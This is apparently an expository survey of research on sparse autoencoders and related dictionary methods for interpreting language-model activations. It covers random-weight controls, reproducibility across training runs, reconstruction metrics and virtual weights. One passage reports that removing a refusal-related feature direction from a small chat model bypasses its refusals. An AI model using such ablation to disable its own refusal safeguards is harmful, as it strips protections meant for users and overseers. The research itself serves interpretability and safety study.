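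Their example for MLP layers has ten neurons used only to approximate x². Each neuron computes a simple function of x, and the output is a weighted sum of the ten activations. The activation space has ten dimensions, but the rest of the model receives only the component along one direction, which is set by the output weights. Changes in the nine directions perpendicular to it have no effect. The same is true of a three-neuron example, which is easier to work through by hand. Its neurons compute max(0, x), max(0, x − 1) and max(0, x − 2), with output weights of 1, 2 and 2.

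- At x = 2 the activations are (2, 1, 0), and the output is 2 + 2 + 0 = 4.
- At x = 3 they are (3, 2, 1), and the output is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9.
- Changing (3, 2, 1) to (5, 1, 1) still gives 5 + 2 + 2 = 9.

Only the direction (1, 2, 2) matters. But as x rises from 0 to 3, the activations move first along (1, 0, 0), then along (1, 1, 0), and finally along (1, 1, 1). Nothing in these activations would lead an autoencoder trained on them to pick out (1, 2, 2).

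The right direction is easy to read off the output weights of this toy layer, but it is harder to find in a real layer. Chughtai and Bushnaq imagine a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 such functions, with ten neurons for each, so the average neuron takes part in 20 functions. Features learned from this layer might still cluster around the right functions. The examples that activate them most would then look almost sensible, and researchers might not notice that anything was wrong.

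An earlier thought experiment, from an online discussion of autoencoders, involves a model that draws animals. Its first thirty layers process the request and produce fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers draw a shape from those numbers without representing any species. If researchers train an autoencoder on the later layers while people request many different animals, it may well find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger dictionary may add "fat giraffe". Those labels would predict activity accurately. But if someone set the fifty numbers to suit a unicorn, the model would draw one, even if the training data contained none. A dictionary of animals would miss this ability, because it comes from the fifty numbers.

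The main reply was that language models do many different things, but only a few of them on any one input. A dictionary that has to cover law, Latin grammar and code as well as animals may not have room for a thousand species, so it might learn the fifty measurements instead. This is plausible, but nobody in the discussion had a way to tell from the activations alone when a dictionary had learned the measurements.

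### Replies to the argument

Chughtai and Bushnaq agree that their examples don't prove that work on activations must fail. Several researchers replied that interventions can filter out features a model doesn't use, because changing such a feature won't change the output. In the three-neuron layer, this test would rule out (2, −1, 0), because moving along it changes nothing. But (1, 1, 1) would pass because adding it raises the output by 5, even though it isn't the direction the model reads. The Apollo researchers similarly said that interventions give some evidence of whether a feature has effects, but asked how anyone would tell a true feature of the model from a direction close to it.

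Another reply was that several levels of description can be correct. A researcher with features for "red square" and "red circle" can add their effects to get the effect of "red", and may also find the finer categories useful. Chughtai and Bushnaq answered that the same defence works for raw neurons. Neuron activations contain everything in the layer, with no reconstruction error, and a researcher who studied the later layers could in principle combine them into the model's features. But a decomposition is supposed to identify which combinations matter.

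The critic who raised this also argued that a basis people can read is valuable even if the model divides things up differently. Researchers who knew which human concepts a layer represented, but not the exact structure in which it represented them, would still know far more than they can learn by examining neurons. The same critic doubted that sparse autoencoders reliably provide this knowledge. The argument for a readable basis seems right, and such a basis may be enough for a functional map, but defending the features this way means giving up the claim that they are parts of the model.

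Transcoders can have the same problem, even though they use both the input and the output of a layer. One commenter imagined an MLP that only rotates a plane in which the data lie on a curve. A transcoder could split the curve into pieces at the input and predict the matching rotated pieces at the output, and its features would still describe the data. Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed, and would prefer methods that use information from several layers at once or that decompose the weights.

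### Dictionaries trained on random models

Thought experiments show that a dictionary could describe the data, but not how often real ones do. One way to find out is to remove what the model has learned and see which results survive. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the residual streams of five versions of the models:

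- the ordinary trained model
- a model with every weight replaced by random numbers that have the same mean and variance as the weight matrix they replace
- the same, but with the trained token vectors left in place
- the model as it was before its first training step
- a noise control, which is the trained model with a new random vector substituted for each token every time it appears

The dictionaries had 64 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, and 32 features were active at a time. Heap's team trained them on 100 million tokens, sampled 100 features from each dictionary and had Llama 3.1 70B write the labels. They scored the labels mainly by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement.

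In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. Reconstruction scores were also broadly similar. In the smallest model, the random versions did worse, so the overlap holds for larger models but not in general. The result for the smallest model fits two earlier ones. Bricken's group found that label scores separate trained from random one-layer models well. In an informal test on the MLP layers of Pythia-70M, most features from the random version were active on more than a tenth of all tokens, with no obvious pattern.

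Looking at the features makes this less mysterious. One from layer 28 of a randomised Pythia-6.9B was active on the token "lat" in a Los Angeles Times web address, in "superlativeness" and in the Russian surname Dovlatov. Its label vaguely described nouns and adjectives in various contexts. Another, in layer 20, was active on "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and "Stark Raving". A random network still turns the same token into similar vectors each time, and individual tokens are rare, so an autoencoder can easily learn a feature for a single token.

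A little algebra shows why random weights needn't destroy this structure. Suppose that the vector entering a layer is a sum of a few features, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the feature directions and $z$ is a list of strengths, most of them zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z$$

The directions change, but the list $z$ stays the same, so it is just as sparse. This isn't a full explanation, because MLPs also have a nonlinear step. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that a random two-layer MLP could make its input look sparser, but they left open which effect matters more in random transformers.

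They did find a measure that separates trained from random models. For each feature, they calculated the entropy of its activity across tokens, which is zero if the feature is active on only one token and rises as the activity spreads. Entropy increased in later layers of the trained models. It was usually lower in the random models, whose features didn't become more complex with depth. When a random model's feature was active on many tokens, its label tended to be poor. Only the trained models had features that were both spread over many tokens and well described by their labels.

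A good label score on a random model shows that a label can predict a feature's activity even when the feature reflects nothing the model has learned. Many features of trained models may still reflect learning, as Heap and colleagues explicitly note. The random model's features can also be true of that model. The "Stark" feature is a correct response claim about it, because the model does carry the identity of the token as far as layer 20. But a researcher who cites an average label score as evidence about a trained model's anatomy ought to give the score for a randomised copy too.

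### Random dictionaries on trained models

Another control keeps the trained model and randomises part of the dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested ordinary sparse autoencoders on artificial data, where the true features are known. They made each vector of 100 numbers by combining about 20 of 3,200 random directions, and gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and sparsity.

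When all the features were equally common, three of the four kinds of autoencoder accounted for about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true directions (BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200). The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four accounted for 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong directions, even when right ones exist.

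The team then trained dictionaries of 73,728 features on real activations from 500 million tokens, mainly at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They compared normal dictionaries with three restricted kinds. A frozen decoder keeps its random initial directions, so training can change only the rule for when each feature is active. A soft-frozen decoder can turn each direction, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). A frozen encoder keeps random input weights, so chance largely determines what activates each feature.

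These are the results for BatchTopK dictionaries with about 160 features active at a time, averaged over three training runs:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Finding a concept with one feature | Editing one fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

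In the concept test, researchers pick the feature that best predicts a property of a text, such as its sentiment or language. Guessing scores 0.5. In the editing test, they might swap feature activations from "Tokyo" into "Paris", then check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still treats its residents as French speakers. On label accuracy, where guessing also scores 0.5, the fully trained dictionary scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88.

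Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that their baselines match fully trained dictionaries, because no single baseline does so on every measure. The frozen decoder comes closest on concepts but is far behind on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. Across all the models and layers in the paper, the fully trained dictionaries were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on concepts and 20 of 30 on editing.

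The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its random start $r$ can be written as $0.8r + 0.6u$, where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $r$, so it can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a useful direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02. But raising the required similarity with $r$ to 0.95, which lowers the reachable similarity to about 0.31, still gave scores of 0.64 on concepts and 0.68 on editing.

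The frozen encoder is a better control for labels, since labels describe when a feature is active. About 30% of its features still scored above 0.7. Among tens of thousands of random features, some will respond to recognisable things, so a few convincing examples from a large dictionary are weak evidence. The team presents this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries, not as a verdict against sparse autoencoders. A new kind of dictionary that beat these baselines by a wide margin would have better evidence behind it.

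### What changes when the training text changes

If a dictionary listed the model's own features, the choice of ordinary text used to train it shouldn't matter much. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* (2025) tests this on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. It counts a feature as shared if some feature in another dictionary points in nearly the same direction. Dictionaries trained separately on the Pile and RedPajama, two large and varied collections of text, shared 29% of their features. Those trained on RedPajama and TinyStories, a collection of synthetic stories, shared 6%. The text doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because dictionaries of this size trained on the same text from different random starting values shared only about 55%. These percentages are probably a little too high, because two features in one dictionary could match the same feature in the other.

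*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024) compares two dictionaries for Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chatbot. One was trained on the Pile and the other on conversations with chatbots, each with 32,768 features and 400 million tokens. The paper tests how well they approximate the model's "refusal direction", which is the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing this direction makes the model refuse less. It took more than 32 features from the Pile dictionary to approximate the direction better than a single feature from the chat dictionary did.

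The chat feature was active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal, and removing its direction bypassed refusals slightly better than removing the refusal direction. The closest Pile feature seemed to be about harm in general and was often active on words such as "bomb". Both dictionaries came from the same model, so a researcher with only the Pile dictionary might have concluded that the model had no specific representation of refusal.

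The dictionary's training text even mattered more than the model. A dictionary trained on the base model (the version before chatbot training) with chat data reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with the Pile. The experiment used one small model and one dictionary for each combination, so it needs repeating, but it helps with a question that Templeton and colleagues left open. They found that chemical elements mentioned often in the training text almost always had features in their dictionaries, while rarely mentioned ones didn't. They couldn't tell whether the dictionary's text or Claude 3 Sonnet's own training text was responsible, because the two were very similar. In the Qwen experiment, changing only the dictionary's text was enough to produce a refusal feature or lose it.

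One remedy is to train the dictionary on text that the model writes itself. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) did this by giving each model only a start-of-text marker and letting it continue. On Pythia 2.8B, two dictionaries trained on such text from different random starts shared 29% of their features, compared with 13% for dictionaries trained on FLAN, a collection of instructions and answers unlike Pythia's own training data. But the model's own text did no better than ordinary web text. On Llama 3.1 8B, dictionaries shared 9% of their features when trained on the model's own text and 11% when trained on the Pile.

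Cho and colleagues also counted "fake features", which they define as those active on more than a tenth of random token sequences. Dictionaries trained on the model's own text had a smaller share of fake features in five of seven models. Training on text that suits the model seems to help somewhat, but the features still describe the activations rather than the model itself.

The best evidence on the other side is recent. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, worked with two large embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained autoencoders on five different distributions of text, and any two of them shared between 26% and 59% of their features. With PCA, most pairs shared 0% and none more than 15%. (These figures aren't directly comparable with those for GPT-2, because the models and methods differ.)

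Their theory is that every representation is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a very long list, and that a dictionary too small for the whole list learns the features most common in its training text. Two dictionaries trained on different texts should then share the features that are common in both. Their example is someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and has to keep a very small vocabulary. A word for "sidewalktree" would be efficient until the person had to describe a tree on its own, so there is pressure to keep "tree" and "sidewalk" as separate words. If the theory is right, the refusal feature was always on the list, and the Pile dictionary was too small to include it.

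Peng and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the atomic features are the only efficient way to describe the representations exactly. One condition is that every combination of features occurs, up to the largest number that can be active at once. The example of colours and shapes doesn't meet this condition, because no object in it is both blue and red, so the theorem doesn't rule out "blue square" as a feature. The proof concerns the most efficient description of the representations, so it is about what Chughtai and Bushnaq would call features of the activations.

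The overlap shows that many features aren't quirks of one collection of text. They could still be patterns common to all ordinary text, and dictionaries trained on a randomised model might contain those too. Repeating the measurement on randomised copies of the two embedding models would show how much of the overlap depends on what the models have learned.

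## Checking whether the dictionary is complete and repeatable

Peng and colleagues changed the training text and looked for features that stayed the same. A simpler test keeps the text and the model the same and changes only the autoencoder's random starting values. If features are parts of the model, a second run should produce much the same dictionary. The dictionary should also include nearly everything the model uses, but this is harder to check because nobody has a complete list to compare it with.

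### How to match the features of two runs

Training puts the features in no particular order, so feature 12 in one run might be feature 9,001 in the next, or might have no counterpart at all. Researchers match them by the cosine similarity of their directions:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

In this invented example, each run has three features and every direction has length 1. The entries are the cosine similarities.

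| | $b_1$ = (0.28, 0.96, 0) | $b_2$ = (0.96, 0, 0.28) | $b_3$ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ = (1, 0, 0) | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| $a_2$ = (0, 1, 0) | 0.96 | 0 | 0.80 |
| $a_3$ = (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.28 | 0 |

One way to match the two runs' features is to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Here it pairs $a_1$ with $b_2$, $a_2$ with $b_1$, and $a_3$ with $b_3$, though the last pair has a similarity of 0. With the usual threshold of 0.7, the runs share two features out of three. Other researchers use a more lenient method and look up each feature's nearest neighbour in the other run. Starting from the second run, all three features have a match, because $b_3$ has a similarity of 0.8 with $a_2$, even though $a_2$ is closer to $b_1$. On real dictionaries, the two methods usually give nearly the same result.

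A threshold of 0.7 accepts directions up to about 46 degrees apart. Even so, few matches are accidents, because random directions in such large spaces are nearly perpendicular.

### Runs that differ only in the random start

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. A feature counted as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same feature in the other dictionary, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. On Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared 30%. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight.

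Many of the unmatched features have good labels. One was about abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations and scored 0.87 on detection, but the feature paired with it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. A researcher who trains one dictionary may therefore miss interpretable features that another run would have found.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappears in other runs. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs, but few features were close to this average. About 52% had a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% had a match in at most 5%. With more training, the share of these rarely matched features fell, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

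These unstable features are active less often than stable ones, so the researchers removed four of them for every stable feature. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. The labels of unstable features are more often about spelling, with the word "substring" appearing in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable features. Stability also distinguishes a trained GPT-2 from a random one, which label scores often fail to do.

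The newest comparison, by Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, used a smaller model, Pythia 70M. They trained dictionaries of 8,192 features, with three random starts at each of three sparsity levels. With 64 features active at a time, 64% of the dictionary's features had matches in both other runs. The share fell to 56% with 128 active and to 3% with 256, a setting at which most features were hardly ever active. One likely reason is that allowing more active features gives an autoencoder more ways to build the same vector.

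Lim and colleagues also checked whether features with similar directions behaved similarly. At the two sparser settings, the activations of matched features had a median correlation of 0.90. They could predict fairly well from a single run which features would recur. Having close neighbours in its own dictionary was the best sign that a feature would recur, which was the opposite of what they had expected.

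### Dictionaries of different sizes

The features in a dictionary depend on its size as well as on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight dictionaries on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, doubling the size each time from 768 features to 98,304. Of the 1,536 features in the second dictionary, 657 (43%) had no match in the first at a similarity threshold of 0.7. One of these unmatched features was active on "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary had similarities of around 0.3.

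To test whether such features added anything, they copied features from the larger dictionary into the smaller one, one at a time. Adding features without a match tended to reduce the reconstruction error, so the smaller dictionary had been incomplete, while adding features with a close match tended to increase it, because the dictionary then represented the same thing twice.

Researchers call it feature splitting when several more specific features in a larger dictionary replace one feature in a smaller dictionary. Bricken's group found a feature for base64, a way of writing data in ordinary characters. A larger dictionary had three features in its place, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text.

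Leask and colleagues found that some features in larger dictionaries resembled several features in a smaller one, as "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square". They then trained another autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of one dictionary, giving it 2,304 features, with about four active for each direction. It split the Albert Einstein feature into pieces labelled as science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words beginning with a capital E. Given only the labels of a feature's pieces, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. The breakdown is far from complete, since the pieces explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, but it still makes it hard to argue that a bigger dictionary brings researchers closer to indivisible units.

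Feature absorption is a worse problem for a map. Paulo and Belrose describe a dictionary with one feature for words that start with L and another for the token "lion". The general feature may be inactive on "lion", even though its label applies. This can happen because the sparsity term favors using fewer active features. Suppose that starting with L adds (1, 0) to the activation and being about lions adds (0, 1), so "lion" gives (1, 1). Features along (1, 0) and (0, 1) would both have to be active on "lion". If the second feature points along (1, 1) instead, it can rebuild the activation alone, and the L feature switches off. Someone who used the L feature as a detector would then miss the token "lion" and couldn't tell this from the feature's label.

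### Training methods that improve agreement

Part of the disagreement depends on the kind of autoencoder. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several kinds on GPT-2, all with 16,384 features:

| Autoencoder | Active features | Variance explained | Features in nearly all runs | Features in almost none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.88 | 72% | 3% |
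| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several sparsity levels. The oldest design, ReLU, is the most repeatable but rebuilds the activations least accurately. The same team pooled the distinct features from several TopK runs, kept the ones that recurred most often, and used them as the starting point for a new dictionary, which they trained briefly. It had few unstable features and still explained almost as much variance as usual. This method requires several training runs instead of one.

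Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights. The penalty raised the share of live features that passed a strict match across three runs on Pythia 70M from under 2% to about 35%. But it also cut the number of live features from 16,384 to 1,699 at the sparsity level where they were counted, so the number of shared features rose only from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from arriving at a better dictionary size.

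Their unpenalised dictionaries also show that match rates are hard to compare across papers. Fewer than 10% of features had a match even when they compared only decoder directions, yet Lim and colleagues got 64% on the same layer of the same model. The dictionaries differed in size, and the amount of training may matter too. When Lim and colleagues excluded features that were in only one of the two other runs, 15% of the remaining features were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion.

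Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, urged the field to measure consistency routinely. Using well-chosen TopK dictionaries, they reached an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features. Gemma Scope 2 users can run a limited version of this test because McDougall and colleagues released dictionaries trained from additional random starts for some layers, at one combination of size and sparsity.

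### What the reconstruction leaves out

The dictionaries in Gerasimov's comparison failed to reconstruct between 10% and 17% of the variance. But variance is a poor guide to how much the error affects the model's predictions. McDougall's team found that the unexplained share of variance was about the same for dictionaries of the residual stream, the MLP outputs and the attention outputs, but replacing the real vector with its reconstruction hurt predictions more in the residual stream.

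Researchers measure this harm by the model's loss, its average penalty for poor next-token predictions. They often convert it to a score called loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{zero} - L_{SAE}}{L_{zero} - L_{model}}$$

Here $L_{model}$ is the normal loss, $L_{SAE}$ is the loss with the rebuilt vector, and $L_{zero}$ is the loss when zeros replace the vector. With invented losses of 2.00, 2.24 and 12.00, the score is 9.76/10.00, or 97.6%. If training such a model with ten times as much compute lowers its loss by about 11%, then a loss of 2.24 is what the model would have reached with a tenth of its training compute. The score is still 97.6%, mainly because replacing the vector with zeros raises the loss so much.

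This happened with GPT-4. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million features on the model. The dictionary recovered 98.2% of the loss, but the resulting predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Newer dictionaries may do better or worse. The formula that gives the more flattering 98.2% is still in use, for instance in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

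*SharedSAE* (2026) replaces the zeros with the average activation, which is a harder baseline to beat. Leask and colleagues calculated both versions. Their smallest GPT-2 dictionary recovered 91.5% of the loss against zeros and 87.6% against the average, and their largest recovered 98.0% and 97.0%. A simpler measure is the rise in loss itself. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports a rise of between 0.5% and 2.1% on four layers of Gemma 2 2B. On the invented scaling curve above, a rise of 2.1% would correspond to losing about a third of the compute. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports that a short extra round of training, aimed at the model's predictions, significantly reduces the gap.

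Bigger dictionaries also reduce the error, but perhaps not to zero. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their GPT-4 results in which one part of the error shrinks as the dictionary grows and the other depends only on $k$, the number of active features:

$$\text{floor}(k) = e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}$$

This gives 20% of the variance for $k = 32$ and 18% for $k = 128$, however many features the dictionary has. The extrapolation can't hold for arbitrarily large dictionaries. As they point out, an infinitely large dictionary could have a separate direction for every possible activation and rebuild each one with a single active feature. That dictionary would explain nothing, despite having no error.

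None of these scales measures what share of the model's features a dictionary has missed. Rare features barely affect the average loss, so a dictionary could miss thousands of them and still score high. McDougall and colleagues list measuring how much is missing, and how much it matters, among the field's open problems.

### Several features on one curve

A list of separate directions is poorly suited to concepts that vary continuously. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, a 2026 paper from the company Goodfire, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues examined the activations of Llama 3.1 8B on sentences that differed mainly in one thing, such as the day, the year or the temperature. The activations lay along smooth curves and surfaces, which the paper calls manifolds. Moving the activations along the path from Wednesday to Thursday also changed the model's predictions smoothly.

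A dictionary can cover a curve with a small fixed group of features that work like coordinates, or shatter it into stretches with a separate feature for each. All five kinds of autoencoder that Bhalla's group trained on Llama did something in between, which they call dilution. On the curve of years, some features were active for years with the same last digit, and others followed the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* shows two features at opposite ends of the temperature curve, one labelled as cold weather and the other as extreme heat. Someone reading the labels one by one could easily miss that both features lie on the same curve.

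Two equally good runs can also learn different features when the data lies on a curve. For a circle in a plane, one run might learn three features pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another might learn features at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Any point on the circle lies between two neighbouring directions, so either dictionary can rebuild it exactly with at most two active features. But the closest directions in the two runs are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, so a matching threshold of 0.7 gives no shared features.

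Gerasimov and colleagues produced this effect with artificial data in which eighty true features pointed in general directions and twenty lay in a single plane. The eighty reappeared in almost every run, but the twenty had matches only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable features of different runs also occupy similar subspaces, which suggests that the runs are dividing the same region in different ways. The GPT-2 evidence is weaker because the subspace has an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, and agreeing on most of the space is much easier than agreeing on a plane.

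If the curve is the real unit, researchers need to group its features. Bhalla and colleagues did this by looking for features that tend to be active together or to exclude each other. They recovered the temperature and colour structures and found a new one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Grouping features by the similarity of their directions didn't produce the correct groups. Bhalla and colleagues regard their method as a workaround until someone designs a dictionary for curved structures.

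### When disagreement is harmless

A defender of feature maps might reply that brain atlases disagree too. Anatomists have counted anywhere from 8 to more than 200 areas in the cortex, and few people conclude from this that it has none. This is a fair answer to some of the results on dictionary size. A researcher who wants a coarse map can use a small dictionary, just as a surgeon and a geneticist might want different atlases.

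The comparison with brain atlases is a much weaker answer to the results on random starts. The atlases came from different people using different methods on different brains. A new random start is like one team running the same procedure twice on the same scans and getting two different maps. Dictionaries also have no shared tissue on which to overlay them, so researchers have to compare them by their features' directions and activity.

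The useful test is whether one dictionary can be translated into the other. If three base64 features in one dictionary together cover what a single feature covers in the other, the difference is one of resolution. The same is true of two sets of directions that rebuild the same circle. An unmatched feature may be another such case, so it is worth checking whether a group of features from the other run can replace it before dismissing it as an artefact. If no group can, either the other run missed something or the method produced the feature. Absorption clearly comes from the method, since "lion" starts with L regardless of the sparsity term.

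Passing this test is stronger evidence for the group of directions than for any one direction in it. If directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees do the same job as directions at 60, 180 and 300, we have little reason to think any of the six is a part of the model, and better reason to think the plane containing them is.

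## Checking the features against the model's weights

Two runs can agree on a feature because both found the same pattern in the data, so agreement alone doesn't link the feature to the model's parts. Researchers can link them by calculating what the model's fixed weights do with the feature's direction. The simplest such calculation measures how strongly an earlier feature connects to a later one.

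### Virtual weights

Suppose an earlier feature $i$ has the decoder direction $d_i$, and a later feature $j$ has the encoder row $e_j$. When feature $i$ is active at strength $f_i$, it contributes $f_i d_i$ to the residual stream. Later layers only add to the stream, so this vector is still in the sum when the encoder of feature $j$ reads it. If $r$ is everything else in the stream and $b_j$ is the encoder's constant, the encoder computes

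$$e_j\cdot(r + f_i d_i) + b_j = (e_j\cdot r + b_j) + f_i\,(e_j\cdot d_i)$$

The last term is the direct effect of feature $i$ on feature $j$. It multiplies an activation, which changes with the input, by a number that doesn't. That number is the virtual weight:

$$V_{ij} = e_j\cdot d_i$$

For example, if $d_i = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $e_j = (2, 1)$, the virtual weight is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and feature $i$ at strength 3 adds 6 to the sum that determines whether feature $j$ is active. Elhage and colleagues introduced virtual weights for connections between a transformer's own parts, and the calculation is the same for features. Virtual weights, like the connections between neurons, do not change when the whole model is rotated.

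A large virtual weight between features in two residual-stream dictionaries may only reflect the stream carrying a vector forward, for example when both dictionaries contain a "French text" feature with the same direction. Transcoder features are more informative here because their decoder directions approximate what an MLP adds to the stream.

### Paths through an MLP or an attention head

The earlier feature can also affect the later one through the neurons of an MLP between them. Neuron $k$ has input weights $w_k$ and output vector $v_k$, so the feature changes the neuron's sum by $w_k\cdot d_i$ per unit of activation, and the later encoder picks up $e_j\cdot v_k$ of the neuron's output. With simple neurons that set negative sums to zero, the strength of all these paths together is

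$$P_{ij}(x) = \sum_k (e_j\cdot v_k)\;g_k(x)\;(w_k\cdot d_i)$$

where $g_k(x)$ is 1 if neuron $k$ is active on input $x$ and 0 if it isn't. (The formula holds for changes too small to switch a neuron on or off.) Suppose there are two neurons. The path through the first has a strength of 3 × 2 = 6, and the path through the second has a strength of −4 × 1 = −4.

- On an input that activates only the first neuron, the earlier feature excites the later one with strength 6.
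- On an input that activates only the second, it inhibits the later one with strength −4.
- If both neurons are active the strength is 2, and if neither is, it is 0.

The weights are the same in all four cases, but whether the connection is excitatory, inhibitory or absent depends on the input.

The strength of a connection through attention also depends on the input. A head applies a fixed matrix to what it reads at one token, then multiplies the result by the share of attention that another token gives to the first. If the matrix alone gives a connection a strength of 5, the actual strength is 4.5 when the share is 0.9 and 0.5 when it is 0.1. A single wiring diagram with one number per connection can therefore be exact only for direct paths. For other paths, it has to leave out the input-dependent part, average over many inputs, or describe one input at a time.

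### Two pairs of features

Two features can activate together even when the virtual weight between them is 0. In an invented model with four numbers in its residual stream, an earlier feature A has the label "French text" and a later feature B has the label "accented letters". The stream's second number is 2 on French passages and 0 on all others. Both features have the encoder row (0, 1, 0, 0), which reads this number, so both activate on French passages. But A writes along (1, 0, 0, 0), which B does not read, so the virtual weight from A to B is 0.

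Earlier feature C is about chemical formulas and writes along (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8). Later feature D is about verse and reads along (0, 0, 0.8, 0.6), so their virtual weight is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. D is active only if its sum exceeds 3. On chemistry passages, C is active at strength 2 and adds 1.92 to D's sum, which isn't enough. On verse, other parts of the model bring D's sum to 4. A sample of 1,000 passages gives these results:

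| | A and B | C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Passages that activate the earlier feature | 200 | 40 |
| Passages that activate the later feature | 200 | 30 |
| Passages that activate both | 200 | 0 |
| Virtual weight | 0 | 0.96 |
| Change in the later feature's sum if someone removes the earlier one | 0 | −1.92 |

A map based on co-activation would connect A to B but not C to D. However, removing A does not affect B, because French text activates both. A map based on virtual weights would connect C to D, although C never switched D on or off in the sample. The connection could still matter on an unusual input. For example, if a chemical formula appears in a line of doggerel that brings D's sum only to 2, C raises the sum to 3.92 and D becomes active.

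Co-activation can therefore show only that two features could have interacted. A virtual weight shows what the direct connection would do if the earlier feature were active, but not whether that effect ever makes a difference. Even when the virtual weight is zero, the earlier feature could still affect the later one through an MLP or an attention head. Neither measure shows that A or C is the right unit.

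### Reading a single feature from its weights

Virtual weights between features depend on two dictionary entries, either of which could be wrong. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, instead compare each feature with weights that belong to the model. They use public residual-stream dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and make four comparisons, none of which needs any text:

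- The encoder row with the model's token vectors gives the tokens that should activate the feature.
- The decoder direction with the weights that score next tokens gives the tokens that the feature directly promotes.
- The decoder direction with the query weights of each head in the next layer shows how the feature changes what a token looks for.
- The decoder direction with the key weights of those heads shows how the feature changes the attention that a token attracts.

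(A head computes a query at one token and keys at the tokens it can read from, and pays most attention where query and key match best.)

Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its tokens form a coherent group. The top ten tokens must have similar spellings and similar vectors, and the scores must be concentrated on a few tokens. The cutoff for each of these three criteria is the median at one chosen layer. For promoted tokens, that layer is about two-thirds of the way through the model. One feature that passes, from layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B, promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

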